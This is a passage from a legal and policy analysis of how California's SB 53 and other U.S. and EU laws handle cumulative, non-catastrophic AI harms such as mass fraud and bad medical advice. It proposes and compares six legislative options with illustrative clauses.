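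Americans for Responsible Innovation, another critic of SB 53, objects that the act does not require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk to reduce it. The group does not criticize the single-incident test. For the same reason, widening the act's definition to include cumulative harm would achieve little by itself, since developers would have to study and describe that harm but not prevent it.

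A definition without a single-incident test would not end the argument either. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the EU's definition, which has no such test, for covering only the most advanced models and for requiring an impact on the Union market. The paper objects to the market requirement because harms to fundamental rights and democratic values are not market effects.

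### Whether thresholds steer research

Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds determine which harms institutions focus on, and that deaths and property damage fit thresholds more easily than diffuse harms. If they are right, the single-incident test could affect what companies study as well as what they report.

However, some of the evidence suggests that SB 53 copied companies' priorities more than it shaped them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework five months before the bill became law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes another developer for leaving out persuasion without explicit justification. That developer considers only outcomes that are "instantaneous or irremediable" and meet three other criteria. Companies were therefore excluding slow harm by choice, and Wiener says SB 53 grew out of promises they had already made.

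Legal definitions do change what companies write. xAI quoted California's definition in its framework two days before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in a document meant to comply with the EU's code. Academics have started to use the figures too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that its definition of an AI catastrophe is consistent with SB 53's. None of this shows that a company moved researchers or money from one risk to another. Checking this would require staffing and spending figures from before and after the law, which companies rarely publish.

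### Companion chatbots

The claim that other laws cover cumulative harm is strongest for chatbots and children. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to operators of *companion chatbots*, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users in crisis to help. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Successful claims by 50,000 people would total at least $50 million, but each person would have to prove their injury.

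Newsom said the act's reporting would help policymakers understand how chatbots affect mental health, according to a California Legislature analysis of a related bill. The yearly count of crisis referrals won't help much, because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the chatbot has more users or if the company gets better at noticing distress. An earlier draft would have required counts of how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to another California Legislature analysis. The second count would have been much better evidence of the chatbot's contribution.

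Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, goes further. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. From July 2027, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess whether it puts them at risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy or unlawful discrimination (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Independent auditors will check compliance. Public prosecutors can sue, as can a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf (CalMatters, 2026).

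This is close to the duty that critics find missing from SB 53, because the risks do not have to involve 51 victims or a single event. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* also lists excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family among the outputs that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. That kind of harm can build up over hundreds of conversations with one child.

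Adam's Law is limited mainly by age. An operator that identifies and excludes minors has to check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids the risk assessment. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated on this point. Adam's Law does little for an adult who develops psychosis after months of conversation with a chatbot. SB 243 would help only if the case involved suicide or self-harm, or the chatbot misled the person into thinking it was human.

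### Deepfakes and fraud

Deepfake laws mostly deal with one image at a time. MultiState reports that in 2025, Rhode Island and Connecticut passed laws on sexual deepfakes and Pennsylvania passed one on deepfake fraud. The federal Take It Down Act, also from 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

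The federal law helps victims who find an image and report it, but it does not require developers to check before release whether their models will produce such images in large numbers. Many of the Grok images would probably fall outside the law because they showed people in underwear or swimwear, and its definition of an intimate image mostly requires nudity or sexual conduct.

Fraud law can add up small losses. Federal prosecutors can treat thousands of thefts as parts of one scheme, and judges consider the total loss at sentencing. But ten million thefts by unconnected people are still separate crimes. The defendants must also have intended to deceive, and a developer that only suspected some of its customers of fraud would rarely have that intent.

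Consumer protection law comes closer to reaching the developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an unfair business practice that causes substantial injury, and since 1980 it has accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for a website that made it easy to create cheques on other people's bank accounts, even though fraudsters wrote the cheques.

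A regulator could try the same argument against a developer whose model writes scam letters. The developer would reply that it bans fraud and that its model has far more legitimate uses. The FTC also seems unlikely to bring such a case soon, since in December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could produce fake customer reviews.

### Product liability

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging, among other claims, that ChatGPT was a defective product and the company was negligent. Similar suits have followed. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's case from June 2026 as part of mounting litigation, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on October 16. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another October case, in which parents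 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medicine that was keeping their daughter alive.

Each of these plaintiffs has to prove that the chatbot contributed to one person's death or injury. OpenAI can dispute both that it owed a duty and that the chatbot caused the harm. In a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

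The total harm to users can still matter in a lawsuit. Under one of California's tests, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, so a jury can hear about the danger to other users. When setting damages, the jury can consider the danger to others in deciding how badly the company behaved, but under a 2007 U.S. Supreme Court decision it cannot punish the company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit.

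Lawsuits give developers a reason to look for harm before release, but they can also discourage it, because a company that measures how often its chatbot leaves users worse off creates records that the next plaintiff will ask for. A legal duty to measure this harm would prevent companies from choosing not to know about it.

| Law | Who has the duty | Does it consider total harm? | Status in December 2026 |
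|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | It counts crisis referrals, not injuries | In force, with yearly reports from July 2027 |
| Adam's Law | Mainly operators that admit children | Operators assess risks to children before release, with no minimum number of victims | Most duties start in July 2027 |
| Take It Down Act | People who publish images, and platforms | No | In force |
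| Fraud law | People who deceive others | Yes, within one scheme | In force |
| FTC rules on unfair practices | Most businesses | Yes | In force, but the FTC has dropped its order against Rytr |
| Product liability | Companies that make or sell a product | Partly, when judging the design | Families filed new suits in October |

Other laws therefore cover more cumulative harm than critics of SB 53 sometimes suggest, especially harm to children. But no law in the table requires frontier developers to estimate the total harm to adults from fraud, bad medical advice or worsening mental illness before they release a model.

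Some of these protections may also be temporary. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a federal law can take years to update even when most people agree on the change. Forlini reports that OpenAI, which favoured a national approach in 2025, helped negotiate Adam's Law and then supported it, so the industry may now oppose such acts less. But if Congress adopted SB 53's definition and overrode state AI laws in general, it would keep that narrow definition and remove the chatbot acts that are supposed to complement it.

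## Ways to write cumulative harm into frontier AI law

A legislature could make frontier AI law cover cumulative harm by borrowing from existing rules on cybersecurity, terrorism insurance, cars, medicines and the environment. The six options based on these rules differ in whether they keep a severity threshold and in how much a developer has to know about the people its model harms.

Two earlier examples help compare the options. In one, ten million unconnected frauds of $200 each occurred over a year. In the other, a flawed update misstated medicine doses and seriously injured 80 users over six months. Neither fits the current conduct list, and the first three options mainly change how harm is counted, so they would make no difference to either case unless the legislature also widened or dropped that list.

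### Count related events together

American public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident if it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule sets no dollar figure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident, in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences" that endangers a company's systems or data.

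The SEC's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023) gives two examples of a series. In the first, one attacker makes many small, continuous attacks on the same company. In the second, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability, and their combined attacks disrupt the company's business. The second example is more useful for AI because the attackers need no shared plan, whereas the July 2025 draft of SB 53 linked harms only through one "scheme, or course of conduct".

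The SEC originally proposed a broader rule that would also have required companies to disclose incidents that were individually immaterial but had become material in total. Critics replied that this was vague and that companies would need extensive controls to track every trivial event. The SEC dropped the proposal and instead told companies to interpret "incident" broadly. This is a useful precedent for lawmakers because it kept a way to combine linked events without making companies add up every incident.

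An illustrative clause for an AI law:

> "Incident" includes a series of related occurrences that result from the same weakness in a frontier model, even if different people cause them.

The flawed update would probably qualify, since all 80 injuries come from the same faulty version. It is harder to argue that the frauds qualify. A lawyer could say that a model that writes scam letters has a weakness, but a fake landlord's message may look just like a real landlord's, and a model that refused to write either would be much less useful.

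The main problem with this option is that "related" has no clear boundary. Some vagueness is workable under the SEC's rule because the company that was attacked can examine its own systems and add up its own losses. An AI developer would have to connect harms to strangers before they happen, because the AI acts require developers to assess risks, whereas the SEC's incident reports cover attacks that have already happened.

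### Count repeated incidents with the same cause

Two European rules are more precise about which events belong together. The first comes under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which deals with computer failures and cyberattacks at banks and other financial companies. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), incidents that are too small to report individually count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

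- They have happened at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

Unless intruders have broken in, an incident usually counts as major only if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of several thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected customers or more than €100,000 in costs. Suppose a bank with two million customers has three short outages in five months because of the same faulty program. Each affects 40,000 different customers and costs €40,000, below both thresholds. Together they affect 120,000 customers and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report them as one major incident. Banks must check for such patterns every month, though the rule exempts very small companies and some others.

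The second rule, under the EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies to digital businesses such as cloud providers. According to Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), it has the same six-month period and also requires a shared root cause, but only financial losses can be added together. The total must exceed €500,000 or 5% of the company's yearly turnover, whichever is lower, according to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*. Only the company's own direct losses count, so a similar rule for AI would have to include losses to other people.

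The European Commission counts repeated incidents because they can reveal serious weaknesses in how a company manages risk. That reasoning applies well to AI. If a model injures people in the same way for months, its developer has probably missed something, even if no single injury would have attracted attention.

Illustrative clause:

> Harms that occur within any six-month period and have the same apparent root cause in a frontier model count as one incident.

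This is close to the "same origin" wording in nuclear treaties and the batch clauses in insurance policies, but with a time limit. It would cover the flawed update, which injured 80 people in six months. If those injuries had been spread evenly over a year, any six months would include only about 40, below the threshold. The $2 billion of frauds, spread evenly over a year, would also fall short, because any six months would include exactly $1 billion and the threshold is *more than* $1 billion. The European rules require at least two incidents within six months but do not specify whether later ones count toward the total.

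The biggest difficulty is deciding what the root cause is. Engineers can often trace a bank's outages to one program, but a fraud has several causes, including the fraudster's decision, the bank's weak checks and the model's help. A company also has some freedom to divide one problem into several. The developer of the flawed update could attribute 45 injuries to an error about children's doses and 35 to an error about drug interactions, so neither group would exceed 50.

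### Use a yearly total

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002, Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares very large losses with them. The U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* now allows federal payments only if the industry's insured losses from certified acts of terrorism exceed $200 million in a calendar year, and those losses can come from several unrelated attacks. The threshold was $100 million in 2015 and rose by $20 million a year until 2020.

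The programme also requires an attack to cause $5 million in insured losses before the government can certify it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. Forty-one attacks costing $5.1 million each would pass the yearly trigger, with a total of $209.1 million, but fifty attacks costing $4.9 million each would not count, even though they would total $245 million.

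The minimum can exclude attacks that seriously hurt people. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed three people and injured hundreds, but AIR Worldwide, a company that models catastrophes for insurers, reported that insured losses from the attack were not expected to reach the minimum. The Treasury did not certify the attack.

An AI law could use a yearly total without a minimum for each event. An illustrative version:

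> A large frontier developer shall assess the risk that, in any 12-month period, its frontier models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, whether or not these arise from one incident.

This would cover the flawed update and, seemingly, the frauds. But a developer might count only the losses that its model added, which could bring the frauds below the threshold. Adding a minimum loss per incident would not help, because a minimum set at the same proportion as the terrorism programme's would exclude every fraud. That programme's minimum for one attack is 2.5% of the yearly trigger. The same proportion of $1 billion is $25 million, which is 125,000 times the size of each fraud.

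The hardest part is working out how much of the total harm is attributable to one developer. The terrorism programme mostly avoids this problem because its trigger uses the whole industry's losses. The Treasury Secretary also decides which attacks count, and nobody can challenge that decision in court. A legislature could take a similar approach to AI, for example by requiring every large developer to assess its own contribution once recorded losses from AI-related fraud passed $1 billion in a year. The FBI's count for 2025, $893 million, would have fallen just short. An industry-wide trigger would be much easier to measure, but careful developers would have to do extra work because of careless ones.

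The terrorism programme ends on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it again. The deadline gives Congress a reason to reconsider the figures. The thresholds in the state AI acts have no expiry date, so they will stay the same until someone amends them, even if they prove far too high or too low.

### Require regular reports of totals

Some safety laws make companies report small harms without waiting for a total to pass a threshold. Congress passed one of them, the TREAD Act, in 2000, after Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles in a series of fatal crashes. Under the resulting regulation, in FindLaw's copy, manufacturers of at least 5,000 light vehicles a year have to report every three months on:

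- each incident in which someone claims that a vehicle killed or injured a person;
- the number of claims for property damage;
- the number of consumer complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field;
- the number of vehicles produced.

Manufacturers sort the counts by model, model year and component, such as steering, air bags or lane departure prevention. Modern Tire Dealer's *NHTSA releases 'final' early warning reporting regulations* notes that the counts include property damage claims of any amount, so a claim for a $200 dent adds as much as one for a destroyed car.

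Production figures make the complaints easier to interpret. If one model has 60 steering complaints for 20,000 cars and another has 90 for 300,000, the first has fewer complaints but ten times the rate.

Similarly, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires drug companies to report harmful events associated with a drug "whether or not considered drug related". A company has 15 days to report an event that is serious and missing from the drug's label. It reports other events every three months for the first three years after approval, and then once a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can bring back quarterly reports after approving a major change to the drug. An AI regulator could likewise ask for more frequent reports after a major update.

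The periodic reports must also include the company's analysis and any action it has taken. Under the same rule, submitting a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. A similar provision for AI would make developers less afraid that measuring harm would create evidence against them, although plaintiffs might still find the data useful.

An illustrative clause could combine these features:

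> Every three months, a large frontier developer shall report, for each of its frontier models, how many people used the model and how many reports of death, injury or financial loss the developer received about it, by type of harm, whether or not the developer accepts responsibility.

This would be a good way to detect the flawed update. If one in four injured users complained, the developer would receive 20 reports in six months, or about ten per quarter. If it normally received one or two per quarter, the increase would be obvious long before total injuries reached 51.

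Relying on complaints would work badly for the frauds, because victims rarely know which model wrote a message and have no reason to complain to its developer. The clause could also require developers to report how many accounts they close for fraud. But that number might rise because a developer got better at catching fraudsters, and it wouldn't show how much money the victims lost.

Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. General Motors sold cars with faulty ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the air bags, a defect that the company's compensation fund linked to 124 deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had early-warning data on the cars for years before the 2014 recall but did not open a formal investigation of the defect. The Transportation Department's inspector general later criticized how NHTSA collected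 and analysed such data.

Outsiders cannot easily catch what NHTSA misses, because the agency keeps the data on complaints, warranty claims and field reports confidential. An AI law should therefore pair the reports with published totals, or at least require an investigation of any unusual increase.

### Name further harms

Another approach is to add particular harms to the law. Utah's HB 286 would have added children's safety. State Representative Doug Fiefia unveiled the bill in January 2026, arguing that AI was already shaping children's lives and that the rules had not caught up (Deseret News, 2026).

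The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a revised version of the bill, would have required certain frontier developers to publish public safety plans, child protection plans, and summaries of their risk assessments. According to BillTrack50, which follows state legislation, developers would also have had to report child safety incidents as well as catastrophic ones. Deseret News reported that some of the state's AI policy experts feared Fiefia's proposals would slow progress and conflict with the Trump administration. The House did not pass the bill and filed it with other failed bills on March 6.

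U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the bill would require advanced AI developers to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill's text defines to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

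Erosion usually happens gradually, so "incident" is an awkward word for it. If employers slowly replaced two million workers with AI agents, it would be hard to identify the incident that eroded the labour market. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would also let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system", but the definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). A state could similarly let an expert agency propose changes to its definition of catastrophic risk and leave the final decision to legislators.

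Illustrative clause:

> "Covered risk" means a catastrophic risk, or a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to widespread consumer fraud or to serious injuries from incorrect medical advice.

This would cover both examples, but only because it names them. HB 286 would probably have helped with the flawed update only if children were among the injured. The categories of erosion in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill don't obviously include ordinary fraud or wrong medical advice.

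Legislators can name only the harms they know about or can imagine. In 2022, few would have thought to list psychosis in people who talk to chatbots for hours a day. Legislators also face pressure to name harms that attract public sympathy, which may be why legislation on children's safety has done better than legislation on adults' losses to fraud. Bills that name specific harms can still pass, as Adam's Law did in California.

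### Require an open-ended assessment

A legislature could instead require developers to assess a model's effects on society in general and leave them to identify the harms. The closest precedent in AI law is the EU's requirement to assess systemic risks.

American environmental law has a much older precedent. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must prepare a "detailed statement" on the environmental effects of major actions that significantly affect the human environment. Regulations from 1978 also required them to consider cumulative effects, including those of "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency approving one small road through a wetland therefore had to consider the roads already there and those likely to follow. The Trump administration withdrew the regulations in 2025, but the act remains in force.

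An illustrative clause for AI:

> Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish an assessment of its reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, economic security and society as a whole, including effects that are significant only in combination.

The developer would have to consider fraud before releasing its model. It would have to consider wrong medical advice before releasing the flawed update only if that update counted as a substantial modification. In either case, it could conclude that the effect was too small or uncertain to matter.

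European experience suggests that companies will often reach that conclusion, since the largest signatories of the EU's code of practice list no risks in their published frameworks beyond the code's four main ones. American agencies had the opposite problem because lawsuits encouraged them to include almost everything. Their final environmental statements averaged more than 600 pages between 2013 and 2018.

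The environmental law also does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under an AI law of this kind, a developer could describe harms honestly and at length but have no duty to reduce them. The frontier acts already have this weakness, but it would matter more for harms that developers expected to happen every day.

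### The two cases under each option

The table uses the illustrative clauses and assumes that the legislature has removed the conduct list where an option depends on it.

| Option | Ten million frauds of $200 | Flawed update with 80 serious injuries | Would the conduct list have to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related events | Doubtful, since the fraudsters share a model but perhaps no weakness in it | Probably covered | Yes |
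| Same root cause within six months | Not covered if the losses are spread evenly over the year | Covered, unless the developer can divide the injuries between several causes | Yes |
| Yearly total | Covered if the model added more than $1 billion | Covered | Yes |
| Regular reports | Mostly missed, because victims don't know which model was involved | Reported as far as users complain | No |
| Named harms | Covered, because the clause names fraud | Covered, because the clause names medical advice | No |
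| Open-ended assessment | The developer must consider fraud but can dismiss it | The same, if the update is a substantial modification | No |

Almost every option covers the flawed update more easily than the frauds, because the injuries share a technical cause and some of the victims can tell the developer what happened. A yearly total and a list of named harms cover the frauds best, but the developer would still need data from banks or the police to estimate the losses well.

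A legislature could combine these options, starting with regular reports. Reports don't require anyone to decide what caused each harm, and a few years of data would help the legislature choose a sensible yearly total. Adding a rule that combines related events to a definition that already has a yearly total would add little, because the total counts events whether or not they are related.

### Who could change California's definition

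Only the California legislature can change the wording of SB 53, but it can do so with an ordinary bill. Under section 22757.14, in AGORA's text, the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so it does not include the severity threshold.

Even for those three terms, the department can only make recommendations. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply to it, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes. The first three considerations are sensible tests for a severity threshold too, though a yearly fraud total would do badly on outside checking unless developers had to share their data. The review can change only which companies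 have duties, not which harms they must look for.

The Office of Emergency Services designs the incident report form. The act lists four things that the reporting process must include and does not prohibit further questions, so the office could probably ask whether an incident was part of a series. It could not require a report on an event outside the definition of a critical safety incident.

SB 53 leaves cities little room to act because it overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could argue that the act allows a rule on total fraud losses, since such losses are not a catastrophic risk under its definition. The narrow definition might therefore leave cities more freedom than the legislature intended, although developers would probably challenge such a rule in court.

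### New York's rulemaking power

New York's regulators have more scope. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to implement the RAISE Act. These may include "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency" (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Quarterly totals of injuries or closed accounts might qualify.

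The office's power to add reports does not let it change the definition of catastrophic risk. It might issue guidance on how long one incident can last, because an agency can explain an unclear word in a statute. But it could not reasonably interpret "a single incident" to include ten million unconnected frauds.

New York's courts also limit how far an agency can go under a general grant of power. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could use this case to argue that a frontier AI regulator has no authority to collect data on small frauds. The regulator would have a stronger argument if it asked for information that also helped it detect catastrophic risk. Thefts by unsupervised AI agents would be a good choice, since many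 small thefts could be an early warning of a very large one.

From January 2028, the office must also report to the governor and legislature on critical safety incidents and include any recommendations for updating the act. Pozza and colleagues mention no limit on which definitions these recommendations can address, so the office could propose a new severity threshold, which California's Department of Technology has no mandate to do. But the office's evidence would come mainly from incidents that meet the current definitions, so it may never learn of the cumulative harm that would justify a change.

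### Other states and federal law

Amending one state's law would not change the others. Illinois has its own copy of the definition, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, reports that Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections based on California's. But a developer that prepares one safety framework for the whole country would probably use the widest definition, so a single state could change what companies assess nationally.

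A federal standard could also extend the Illinois act to cumulative harm without an amendment. The act lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead if it matches the state's requirements on incident reports, catastrophic risk assessments and independent audits. If such a standard also covered cumulative harm, a developer that relied on it would violate the act by ignoring its requirements on cumulative harm, though the developer could avoid them by not choosing that standard. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reporting.

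Federal law could end most of these possibilities by preempting, or overriding, state law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, so the administration would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a successful lawsuit. WSGR Data Advisor reported in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York acts. It added that the Illinois act might be more open to challenge because it requires audits.

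If Congress set a national minimum, states could still add a yearly total or regular reports. If it overrode all state rules on frontier developers, only Congress or a federal agency could adopt any of the six options for those companies. If it overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk and copied California's definition of that term, states would lose their power over single disasters but could still argue that they were free to regulate cumulative harm.
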